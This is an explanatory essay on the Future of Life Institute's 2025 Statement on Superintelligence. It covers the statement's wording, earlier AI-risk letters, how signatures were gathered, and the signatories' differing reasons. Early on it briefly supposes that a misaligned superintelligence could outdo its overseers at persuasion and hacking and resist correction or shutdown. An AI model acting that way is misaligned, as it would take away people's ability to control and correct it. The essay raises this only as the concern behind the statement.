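# The Broad Coalition behind the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

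## What did the 2025 statement call for, and what came before it?

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a thirty-word open letter published on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence, which means AI that far outperforms every human at practically every mental task. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work can go ahead safely and the public strongly supports it. Some of the world's best-known AI researchers signed the letter, as did evangelical leaders, a retired admiral, actors, a British prince, and politicians and broadcasters from the left and right.

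The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence opens by calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in force at least until there is "strong public buy-in" as well as "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The statement includes no end date, no authority to impose the prohibition, and no technical test for when a system counts as superintelligent.

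Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, as O'Brien (2025) reported on the day of its release in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. The proposal would shift the burden of proof. Today a company may train any model that no law forbids, and objectors must show that the model is dangerous. Under the signatories' rule, the company would have to wait until scientists and the public were satisfied. The proposal would still act as a ban until those conditions were met, and nobody has set a date for meeting them.

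The thirty words themselves contain no definition of superintelligence. It comes in a preamble, where the institute describes what many leading AI companies hope to build in the coming decade: systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A program that beats everyone at chess falls far short of this. So does one that proves theorems better than any mathematician but cannot run a business or plan an election campaign. The institute's press release has a looser version. There Hardin (2025), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, wrote "most cognitive tasks" in place of "essentially all", and a system could pass that mark a good deal earlier. (The institute's website now shows a date in March 2026 above the release, but it went out with the statement.)

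The preamble also lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence and disempowerment, through loss of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, to national security risks and possible human extinction. The worst of these come from loss of control. People control a machine because they can foresee roughly what it will do, notice when it goes wrong and switch it off. An AI smarter than everyone might be better than its overseers at all of this, and at persuasion and hacking. If its goals differed from the ones its makers intended, which researchers call misalignment, people might be unable to correct it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the first signatories, therefore wants scientists to work out beforehand how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or malicious use. The economic and political fears don't depend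 on misalignment, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly could still leave most people without paid work and give its owner enormous power.

None of this is an objection to AI in general. The preamble begins with the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, and Hardin quotes several signatories who want more of these tools, especially for medicine.

The Future of Life Institute organised the statement. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded the institute in 2014 with four others, including the physicist Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *About us* page gives its mission as steering powerful technologies "away from extreme, large-scale risks and towards benefiting life", with AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons as the main concerns. The institute has more than 35 full-time staff and calls itself the oldest and largest AI think tank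 in the world, though it also lobbies, makes grants and runs public campaigns. A gift of cryptocurrency in 2021, worth about $665 million, made it unusually rich for an organisation of its kind.

### The two letters of 2023

Two and a half years earlier, the Future of Life Institute had made a much more specific proposal. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of about 600 words, was published in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover every important developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit. The letter also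 called on governments to create new regulators, track large pools of computing power, require watermarks for AI-made content, establish liability for harm and fund safety research. A footnote gave examples of technologies on which society had already "hit pause", such as human cloning and changes to the human germline.

The letter drew 31,810 signatures, but no major AI company paused. O'Brien adds that Elon Musk, its most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. The institute admitted in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that someone had shared the text on social media before its release date and that people had maliciously added false names to the list.

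Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the pause letter did lasting harm. He says that opponents have used it for years as a "club" against anyone who warns about advanced AI, by pretending that all such people wanted a pause in 2023. Mowshowitz declined to sign that letter but signed the 2025 statement. He gives no specific cases, so this is one participant's impression. It is plausible, because the letter's demand included a number and a deadline, and after six months everyone could see that it had failed.

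The second text came from a different organisation, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. On 30 May 2023 it published a statement of twenty-two words, which urged the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", on a level with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The researcher David Krueger had suggested using a single sentence, hoping that more people could agree to it. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that Yann LeCun, then a scientist at Meta, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign either.

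The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for no specific action, so the head of an AI company could sign it and keep training larger models. Its force came from its signatories. The center's web page labelled each of them as either an AI scientist or an "other notable figure", so visitors could see how many had expert knowledge of the technology. (Amodei and Hassabis are listed as scientists, Altman and Bill Gates as notable figures.) This is an appeal to expert authority, the weight a claim gets because the people making it have relevant knowledge.

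| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signatories ask | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4; a government moratorium if laboratories refuse | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words | 30 words |
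| Main kinds of signatory | AI researchers, technology entrepreneurs, academics | AI scientists, heads of AI companies, academics from other fields | AI scientists, faith leaders, former security officials, entertainers, politicians, broadcasters |
| Duration | At least six months | None given | Until both conditions hold |

Mowshowitz places the 2025 statement between the other two. It is more prescriptive than naming a priority, but he does not read it as a call to pause anything now. He thinks it covers only work with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence, so people who think superintelligence is far off should expect it to change nothing for years. The policy writer Dean Ball, who opposed the statement, disagreed. He could not see how existing research would continue in practice under a rule of "until proven safe". The text sets no threshold, so either reading is possible,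 and a government that wanted to act on the statement would have to choose between them.

The preambles to the 2025 statement and the extinction statement both give the same purpose, to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who share the concern. Common knowledge is a technical term meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that, and so on. An engineer at an AI company and a dozen colleagues may all be worried but keep quiet because each thinks the others are content. A public list of names can end that silence without telling them anything new about AI.

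### How a norm spreads

In political science terms, the institute is trying to establish a norm. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", meaning a shared expectation about what actors of a certain kind ought or ought not to do. This sense of obligation distinguishes a norm from a habit. People who break a norm meet with disapproval and usually feel they have to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink take such explanations as evidence that a norm exists, even where behaviour has yet to change. Here the actors are AI companies and the governments with power over them, and the proposed norm is that nobody ought to build superintelligence as things stand.

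A norm entrepreneur is a person or group that tries to persuade others to adopt a new norm. One of Finnemore and Sikkink's examples is Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and afterwards helped found what became the Red Cross. Armies then treated captured medical staff as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to convince commanders that this was wrong. Norm entrepreneurs have to make something accepted as normal look unacceptable, and they need an organisation to work from. Tegmark described a similar aim when he told O'Brien that it was important to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" to the point where the US government steps in.

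Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages. Smoking indoors makes a familiar example.

- **Emergence.** Norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a first group. Doctors and campaigners argue that nobody should smoke in offices and restaurants, and most people find them tiresome. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that such arguments became much stronger once people learned what second-hand smoke does to bystanders.
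- **Cascade.** After enough others have adopted the norm, the rest follow quickly, and for different reasons. They want to look respectable, to fit in, or to think well of themselves. A restaurant owner who never cared about the medical evidence bans smoking because the other restaurants have.
- **Internalisation.** People stop discussing the norm. A guest steps outside to smoke without being asked, and nobody remembers that there was an argument.

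A norm passes a tipping point between its emergence and its cascade. For norms among states, Finnemore and Sikkink report that this seldom happens before about a third of all states have accepted the norm, and that it matters which states these are. In their main case, women's suffrage, twenty states had adopted the norm by 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, each under strong pressure from campaigners at home. Some forty-eight more countries followed in the next twenty years, including countries with no such pressure. A norm can also fail to reach a tipping point, as happened with the powerful international campaign against alcohol that many suffrage campaigners also organised. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that scholars have no theory of why tipping happens and cannot predict when it will.

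In this scheme, the October 2025 statement belongs to the first stage. The tipping point depends on how many governments accept a norm, and which ones, so signatures from private individuals help only if they influence governments. Finnemore and Sikkink also report a hypothesis that clear, specific norms do better than ambiguous ones. The statement is only partly clear, because the prohibition is easy to understand but the conditions for ending it are open to argument.

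### Why scientists usually speak first

Norms about dangerous technology have often started with scientists, mainly because scientists see the danger first. In 1939, when hardly anyone outside a laboratory had heard of nuclear fission, physicists in several countries understood that it might make a bomb and went to their governments. The book chapter *Existential Risk and Science Governance* describes how Robert Oppenheimer, Leo Szilard and others raised the alarm after the war.

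Scientists can also sometimes put a norm into practice themselves. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to recommend guidelines for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The guidelines would apply largely to the attendees and their colleagues. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *America and the International Future of Science* presents Asilomar as a success and a model for scientists who want to set ethical norms across borders. The model was still influential in 2017, when the Future of Life Institute chose Asilomar for a conference that produced a set of AI principles. The institute later cited those principles in its pause letter. In 2025 genetic engineers met under the Asilomar name and issued "entreaties" on responsible biotechnology, which Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) examines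 as a kind of performance of responsibility.

An old complaint about this model is that the decision does not belong to scientists. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on gene editing, makes this argument even as it praises leading biologists for asking their colleagues to hold back. It argues that the human genome "belongs equally to every member of our species", so those who decide about altering it must answer to humanity as a whole. The same reasoning applies at least as well to a technology that might put everyone out of work or kill them. AI scientists also face a practical difficulty, because the most advanced systems belong to companies. The researchers who signed in 2023 could not halt the training runs, while the three chief executives who signed in May of that year did not halt those at their own firms, though they could have.

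In October 2025 the institute gathered signatures from well beyond the experts. "In the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds," Tegmark told O'Brien, and he took the new list as a sign that criticism had become mainstream. The institute counts 134,015 signatures, but the range of professions, politics, religions and countries among the signatories is more unusual than their number.

The central question about this statement is whether a young norm gains or loses when its supporters include many people who are not experts. It could gain, because governments listen to voters and churches as well as professors, and because computer scientists have no special standing on what humanity ought to want. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that norm entrepreneurs ultimately argue more about whether something is good than about whether it is true. But part of the case against superintelligence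 is a claim of fact, that nobody currently knows how to control such a system, and an actor's or talk-show host's signature adds no evidence for it. A norm may also be diluted as its supporters multiply, losing precision, credibility or focus, because each new group of signatories must find the wording acceptable.

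## Who signed, who did not, and how were they recruited?

The Future of Life Institute launched the statement with several hundred signatures and used its press release to highlight the signatories it most wanted journalists to notice. In the release, Hardin names twenty-five signatories besides the institute's own leaders, and only three of them do AI research. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised its own open letter, the 2023 extinction statement, told its newsletter readers that no broader group had ever signed an open letter about AI safety. That claim is hard to dispute as far as professions go, but the signatories are much less varied in religion and country.

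### How broad is the list?

The AI scientists were the least surprising signatories. Bengio and Hinton helped to develop the neural-network methods on which today's AI systems run, and Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook. All three had signed the extinction statement. The release counts five Nobel laureates, but only Hinton won for work related to AI. Frank Wilczek and John Mather are physicists, and Daron Acemoğlu is an economist who has written extensively about automation's effect on wages. The fifth, Beatrice Fihn, led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the peace prize in 2017. The prize formally belongs to the campaign, but Fihn has experience in getting governments to sign a prohibition that few other signatories can match. By the end of October the number of laureates had reached eight, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter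 for that month, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

Four former senior US security officials signed the statement. Admiral Mike Mullen was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military post, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Susan Rice was Obama's national security adviser, Jon Wolfsthal worked on nuclear weapons policy at the National Security Council, and Mark Beall directed AI policy at the Pentagon.

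The best-known business signatories are Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, and Richard Branson of the Virgin Group, neither of whom runs a company that builds advanced AI. The entertainers include the actors Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Natasha Lyonne and the musicians will.i.am, Grimes and Kate Bush. Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, appear in the release as "digital safety advocates". A few of these people have closer ties to the AI industry than their jobs suggest. Gordon-Levitt's wife, Tasha McCauley, sat on OpenAI's board until the 2023 upheaval in which Sam Altman briefly lost his post, and will.i.am uses AI in his music.

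The release names no trade unionists, doctors or schoolteachers, although the first concern in the statement's preamble is that people will become economically obsolete.

The political signatories range from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and the conservative radio host Glenn Beck to senior Democrats such as Rice. Seven former members of Congress from both parties signed, as did Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and several British and European parliamentarians. Bannon and Beck are populists with large audiences and no office, while the best-known Democrats belong to their party's establishment. One of them, the former New York congressman Joe Crowley, lost his seat in 2018 to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who challenged him from the left.

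Serving American politicians are much harder to find among the signers. The institute's newsletter mentions only former members of Congress. Mowshowitz includes Don Beyer, a sitting Democratic congressman from Virginia, among the signers he quotes, but Beyer may not have signed. He asks policymakers to consider the danger "raised by these leading thinkers", which someone who praised the letter without signing it could also say. The shortage is a weakness because the norm needs governments to adopt it, and former officials, who can speak freely because they are out of office, no longer make those decisions.

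The religious leaders named in the release are all Christians. Paolo Benanti is a Franciscan friar who advises the Pope on AI, Johnnie Moore is an evangelical leader who was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, and Walter Kim heads the National Association of Evangelicals. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* treats Moore's signature as further evidence of strong concern about AI on the religious right. Two evangelical leaders are weak evidence of that, and Transformer discloses that the institute gives money to its publisher. Still, Catholics and evangelicals are two of the largest religious groups in the United States, and each has a fairly prominent figure on the list.

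The list is least diverse by country. About two-thirds of the twenty-five people named in the release live or work in the United States, and most of the rest are Canadian or European. None is from Africa, Latin America or India, and none is Chinese.

Chinese signatures are especially important because the usual objection to any halt is that China would carry on. Fortune (2026) calls this a "long held belief" and mentions experts who would respond with a treaty like those for nuclear arms control, under which each side could check on the other. The institute's totals are not broken down by country, so they don't show how many signatories work in China. *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, a report in the South Korean newspaper The Asia Business Daily, names two, both at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Andrew Yao won the Turing Award for work on the theory of computation. Ya-Qin Zhang was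 president of the search company Baidu and now runs an institute for research on the AI industry.

There may be a third. The newsletter lists a "Peng Zhang" among AI company executives who signed. This could be Zhang Peng, the head of the Beijing developer Zhipu AI, who signed an earlier safety statement from the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The newsletter doesn't give his company, so the match rests on the name. If they are the same person, a Chinese head of a company that trains large general-purpose models did sign after all.

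Even then, the coalition's Chinese membership is hardly broader than that of its predecessor, the extinction statement. TechNode (2023) found three Chinese experts on that statement when it came out, including Ya-Qin Zhang. Yao had already signed three statements of the International Dialogues, two of them alongside Hinton. The institute therefore seems to have reached few people in China beyond academics who were already discussing safety with Western colleagues. Chinese concern does extend beyond the list. In an interview published by China Daily in February 2026, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, another of the three from 2023, argued that safety should be the top priority with superintelligence. A *People's Daily* commentator conducted the interview, so official Chinese media evidently allow discussion of the subject.

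### How the institute gathered the names

The statement became public on 22 October 2025, but recruiting had started well before. One person who helped recruit signatories later wrote on a web forum that they had circulated the text secretly for some time. They believed the organisers had secured some major signatories before the text reached them. This is only one recruiter's guess, but it fits the launch, because collecting signatures from hundreds of prominent people takes time.

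The list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's website dates the statement to 22 September, exactly a month before the launch. The institute may have settled the wording then, or the month may be a typo. Other evidence of preparation is firmer. The institute released a poll with the statement, and according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025), the pollsters questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) is time-stamped 4:01 a.m. UTC on launch day, one minute past midnight in New York. Journalists almost certainly had the list of signatories in advance and had agreed to hold it, since the story appeared at that minute with famous names in its headline.

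Securing the big names first makes sense, because few people want to be the first or only signatory. A retired admiral whom a charity asks to sign a one-sentence statement about superintelligence has little basis for judging it. If Hinton and Bengio have already signed, the admiral can rely on their judgement of the technology and only has to decide whether to be listed with them. Each signature makes the next easier to get, so an evangelical leader who is asked later can take the admiral's name into account as well.

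Once people have signed a statement, changing a word means going back to all of them, so late recruits can accept or decline the text but can't improve it. The organisers therefore had a reason to start with a short text. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that they kept it minimal to attract diverse signatories. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told him that people already held the belief and that what was missing was "people feeling free to state their beliefs out loud".

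The institute also thought about the order of the names. When Mowshowitz looked at the statement's front page in its first days, ten names came before the first break in the list: Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Wozniak, Branson, Bannon, Beck, Rice, Mullen and Crowley. The scientists come first, which puts expert authority at the top of the page. Two entrepreneurs follow, then two right-wing broadcasters, then Rice, Obama's national security adviser. In the opening lines of the press release, Bannon and Beck come even earlier, directly after Bengio and Hinton and ahead of both Rice and the entrepreneurs.

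None of those ten is an actor or a royal, but the news coverage gave the celebrities more prominence. The headline on O'Brien's report for the Associated Press began with Prince Harry and Meghan, Bloomberg put Harry before Hinton, and Transformer opened with Meghan. The institute could choose where to list celebrities on its own page but could not control the coverage, and many people will have heard of the statement as Prince Harry's.

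CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*, which carried the Associated Press text, describes the presence of Bannon and Beck as an attempt by the organisers to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement, while Trump's staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Transformer reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI. A week before the launch, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had accused an Anthropic executive of fear-mongering.

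Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) described unease about AI among Trump supporters such as Bannon even as Trump embraced the technology, a split the institute did not create. By choosing signatories these supporters already trusted, the institute could reach them without going through the White House. At least some of them heard about the statement, because Turning Point USA, the conservative youth organisation that Charlie Kirk co-founded, reported it on its website, leading with the scientists and entrepreneurs. The report is evidence of attention, not agreement, but the 2023 extinction statement had no comparable messengers on the populist right.

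### How many people signed?

The institute recruited the first several hundred signatories individually, and everyone after that found the website and filled in a form. The form was open from the first morning, so journalists who checked at different hours reported different numbers. The National (2025) reported more than 1,500 signatories on launch day, and The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000.

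| Date | Signatures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025, at the announcement | More than 700 | TIME |
| 22 October | More than 800 | Axios |
| 22 October, 6:10 p.m. | More than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Within days | More than 29,000 | Turning Point USA |
| Within days | 32,214 | Mowshowitz |
| Late October | More than 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
| End of October | Almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute |
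| February 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, list of open letters |
| June 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, list of open letters |
| July 2026 | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute, the statement's own site |

The October figures form a plausible curve, but the 2026 figures contradict each other. The statement's own site showed little more than half as many signatures in July as the institute's list of open letters had in February. Another archived copy of the statement's site shows 70,008, just below the July figure. The institute's number also stayed the same from February to June. A live counter would have changed while people were still signing, so somebody probably entered the number once and did not update it.

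The gap could have arisen in at least three ways. The institute says it verifies every published signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of staff check each one, so 134,015 might be a count from before some of that filtering. The institute has good reason to take such checks seriously, since false names appeared on its pause letter. The larger number might instead include signatures collected by other organisations. The 71,390 already includes 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō, an online campaign group, and other partners could have added more. Or the 71,390 might come from a stored copy of the web page that preserved an old counter, in which case it was out of date by July.

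More than 70,000 people signed, and possibly many more, since the Future of Life Institute's highest published figure is 134,015. Either number is a record for the institute. *FLI Open Letters* gives 34,378 signatures for its previous largest letter, the 2015 one on autonomous weapons. But signing online takes only a minute, and 70,000 people is a small fraction of the public, so the size of the list is weaker evidence of public support than a decent opinion poll would be.

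### The missing company heads

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but none of them was among the names the institute announced in October 2025. Covering the launch for Futurism, Maggie Harrison Dupré also noted the absence of Sacks; Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division; and Musk, who had signed the pause letter.

Tegmark said he had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but had not expected any of them to sign. He said they were "so stuck in this race to the bottom" that they felt they had to keep going or be overtaken.

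This explanation is incomplete. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, but the statement calls for a prohibition, which would stop the rivals too. An executive who felt trapped in a race should welcome that, unless he doubted the rule would ever bind everyone, including Chinese companies, or feared that investors and staff would leave as soon as he signed.

A simpler reason is that a chief executive who signed would be calling for a ban on their own company's stated purpose. The extinction statement did not ask companies to do anything, but the 2025 statement calls on governments to outlaw superintelligence, which several companies publicly say they are building. Altman has described OpenAI as a "superintelligence research company", and Meta has put the word "superintelligence" in the name of its AI division.

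A later letter gives some support to this reading. In July 2026, employees of the large AI companies published a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary. Notebookcheck found that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. So at least some leaders will sign a text about slowing down if it prohibits nothing yet. The comparison is imperfect, because much had changed in nine months. Fortune reports that the Trump administration was by then restricting the release of the most advanced models itself, so asking Washington for such tools was less provocative than it would have been in 2025.

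Some employees below the top ranks of AI companies signed the superintelligence statement, though apparently not many. At the launch, TIME named one current OpenAI employee, the researcher Leo Gao. By the end of the month, the institute's newsletter claimed that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed, but it did not name them or give a number. It also listed Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, as a company executive. Other signatories had already left AI companies, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, who called the statement "basically common sense". The milder statement of July 2026 had 1,293 names when Notebookcheck counted them.

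## How could people who disagree about so much sign the same text?

The statement commits its signatories to very little. Bengio hopes that people will one day reach superintelligence safely, while Johnnie Moore, the evangelical leader, thinks that creating it is immoral. Both could sign without changing their minds because the wording sets a minimum length for the prohibition but leaves open when it should end.

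### What the thirty words commit people to

The signatories "call for a prohibition", which is a demand on other people. They promise nothing about their own conduct, so a researcher at an AI company can sign and keep working there. They also don't say which country's lawmakers should pass the prohibition or who should enforce it.

The prohibition would cover "development", which includes work done before any release. A drug company can work on a compound for years before it asks a regulator for permission to sell it. Under the prohibition, it would be illegal for an AI company to do the equivalent work on superintelligence.

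The next words, "not lifted before", make the two conditions necessary for ending the prohibition but not sufficient. Similarly, a parent who says "no driving before you've passed the test and we've insured you" hasn't promised the car on the day both things are done. Signing therefore doesn't commit anyone to legalizing superintelligence once scientists and the public are satisfied, although many readers assume it does. Someone who wants it banned forever can sign without contradicting that view.

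The statement joins its two conditions with "and", so the prohibition stays in place if either is unmet. If nearly every AI scientist judged the work safe but the public still disliked it, the ban would remain. The scientists must also agree that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". "Will" is more demanding than "can", because a careless company might ignore a safe method. "Controllably" adds another requirement, since a superintelligence that looked after everybody well but took no instructions might count as safe, yet it wouldn't meet this condition. The signatories leave open how broad a consensus and how strong a buy-in would be enough.

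DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a beginner's guide, concludes that the statement is a permanent ban in practice. It argues that neither condition can be cleanly met, so people could end the ban only by persuading others to relax the conditions. That follows only if the conditions can't be met, but a law could define them in a way that makes them achievable.

In its preamble, the Future of Life Institute describes the signatories as people who "oppose a rush to superintelligence". That is milder than the statement they signed, which calls for a prohibition. Many people who oppose a rush would hesitate to support a prohibition.

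### What the signatories thought they were signing

Supporters disagreed about what to call the proposal. Mary-Anne Williams, who has worked in AI for three decades and teaches at UNSW Sydney, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" in an essay that Asia Times republished, and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, by a couple who fund AI and climate research, described it as a pause. The couple had held off from signing earlier calls for a pause, but signed this one because they believed research on preventing misalignment needed more time. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* used "moratorium" in its headline, although Russell had said the proposal was not a moratorium "in the usual sense".

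The signatories' reasons differ more than their labels do. The table draws on the quotations Hardin collected for the press release. Its last column is an inference from each person's words, since nobody asked them this question.

| Signatory | Stated concern | Would a scientific consensus on safety satisfy them? |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, AI scientist | People must learn how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", with a stronger public say | Yes, if the public agreed |
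| Stuart Russell, AI scientist | Developers themselves admit a significant chance of extinction | Probably |
| Jon Wolfsthal, former security official | The technology must not be "unleashed" until its makers know it cannot escape control | Probably |
| Walter Kim, evangelical leader | A race without "clear and morally informed parameters" | Only partly |
| Johnnie Moore, evangelical leader | Superintelligence is dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary" | No |
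| Stephen Fry, actor | Nobody could understand or control it, by definition | He thinks it could never happen |
| Joseph Gordon-Levitt, actor | AI that grooms children, addicts people to "slop" and sells advertising | No, his complaint is about something else |

Gordon-Levitt's reason for signing fits the text worst. He argues that big technology companies really mean chatbots and advertising when they say "superintelligence". Those products may well be what the companies earn money from, but a ban on systems that outperform all humans at nearly everything would leave today's chatbots on sale. He signed largely because of what present systems do to his audience and their children. His signature reflects sincere anger at AI companies, but it is rather poor evidence that he supports this particular prohibition.

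Tegmark described several other signatories' reasons in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from November 2025. He said Admiral Mullen saw losing control of an AI as a national security threat, just like losing to a foreign power. Steve Bannon, he said, worried about American workers who could no longer earn a living and would depend on handouts. Tegmark added that conservatives see such handouts as socialism, while people on the left, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, see them as a gift from a tiny clique in San Francisco that would then hold all the power. (The press release does not list Sanders as a signatory.) Tegmark was an organiser describing other people's motives and had an interest in making them sound coherent, but he had spent a lot of time talking to the initial signatories.

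### The religious reasons

According to Tegmark, faith leaders signed because they thought superintelligence would harm human dignity. He also paraphrased a blunter thought, that they already believed in a God and saw no reason to help "some atheists" build a new one.

Both ideas appear in earlier church documents on AI. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note the Vatican published in January 2025, describes human intelligence as a gift from God that machines imitate only in part, and warns that looking to an artefact for what only God can give is idolatry. A 2019 evangelical statement of principles from the Southern Baptists' ethics commission puts more weight on stewardship. It says that God entrusted the care of creation to human beings alone, and that no technology should take that role from them. Neither document calls for a ban on superintelligence, and the evangelical one even says AI will far surpass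 many human abilities, so a believer could accept everything in both and still decline to sign the 2025 statement.

The two evangelical leaders in the press release draw different conclusions. Kim objects to a race without moral limits and wants people to "harness this amazing technology" to relieve suffering, which is close to the language of stewardship. He leaves room for a superintelligence built slowly and under the right limits, but Moore does not. The most religious-sounding line in the release comes from a former Pentagon official, Mark Beall, who says that superintelligence without safeguards could be "the ultimate expression of human hubris".

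A signatory's worries about dignity or idolatry could remain even if scientists proved that a superintelligence would obey every instruction. It might still make human work and judgement superfluous, and some people might still worship it. The consensus condition doesn't address these worries, but the buy-in condition does, because it lets the public refuse for any reason, including a religious one.

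### Where a law would divide them

For now, all these readings have the same practical consequence. Scientists do not agree that superintelligence would be safe and the public has not approved it, so Bengio and Moore both want nobody to build it, though they would disagree as soon as somebody drafted a law.

Anyone drafting the ban would first have to decide which systems it covers. In the debate, Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser in Trump's White House who became the statement's best-known critic, imagined a future "GPT-7" that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, reasoned about law better than any lawyer and sped up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it would do a great deal of good. It might well be legal under the preamble's definition, because it would not beat everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks. Signatories who mainly fear danger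 could accept that, but such a ban would be useless to Bannon, because the workers he wants to protect would lose their jobs to GPT-7 long before anyone built a superintelligence.

The grounds for refusing permission would be just as contentious. Ball proposed a thought experiment in which the Supreme Court votes on whether each new model is likely to take over the world. He would expect a unanimous vote in the model's favour and would not worry much about the outcome. He then imagined asking a panel of union representatives and other interested parties whether the model might eliminate jobs. That panel could block a safe and useful system. Ball predicted that many signatories had vaguer concerns of this kind, and Gordon-Levitt's quotation supports his prediction. Tegmark agreed that the danger was real and wanted to begin with a single light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative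 case that its system will not overthrow the US government.

That requirement is very different from what the statement asks for. Tegmark explained that the law he had in mind would not define superintelligence. It would work like the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes companies show independent experts that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms before they may sell it. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system and no longer a ban, and complained in his closing remarks that Tegmark had hardly defended the statement. He had a point, because the signatories asked for a prohibition on development, while Tegmark spoke mostly of what companies must show before they launch a system. Wolfsthal also focused on launch when he wrote of what must not be "unleashed". Williams, who wrote that they wanted superintelligence research to stop, would find a licence to launch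 much too weak.

The signatories' sharpest disagreement would be over lifting the ban. If both conditions for lifting it were met, Bengio could support doing so and Moore would have to campaign against it, and both would quote the same statement.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Agreements like this are common in law. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) argued that people who disagree about basic values can live under one legal system because they often make "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they settle what to do without settling the deepest reasons for it. People can support the same law protecting endangered species because they feel obligations to nature, because ecosystems need the species, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Judges work this way constantly, since they have many cases to decide and little time to persuade their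 colleagues to adopt a philosophy. Sunstein also considers the practice respectful, because nobody has to attack another person's most deeply held beliefs to get a result. Moore and Fry, a well-known atheist, likewise did not need to argue about God before signing the statement.

The statement is less specific than an endangered species law, though, because such a law can list the species it protects. Sunstein also describes agreements on a principle but not its application. For example, people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. With some rules of middling generality, people disagree about both the rule's justification and its application. They may accept that the government must not discriminate by race but disagree about the theory of equality behind the rule and whether it forbids affirmative action. The superintelligence statement is most like this last case, because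 its signatories disagree about why superintelligence is bad and what the ban would cover.

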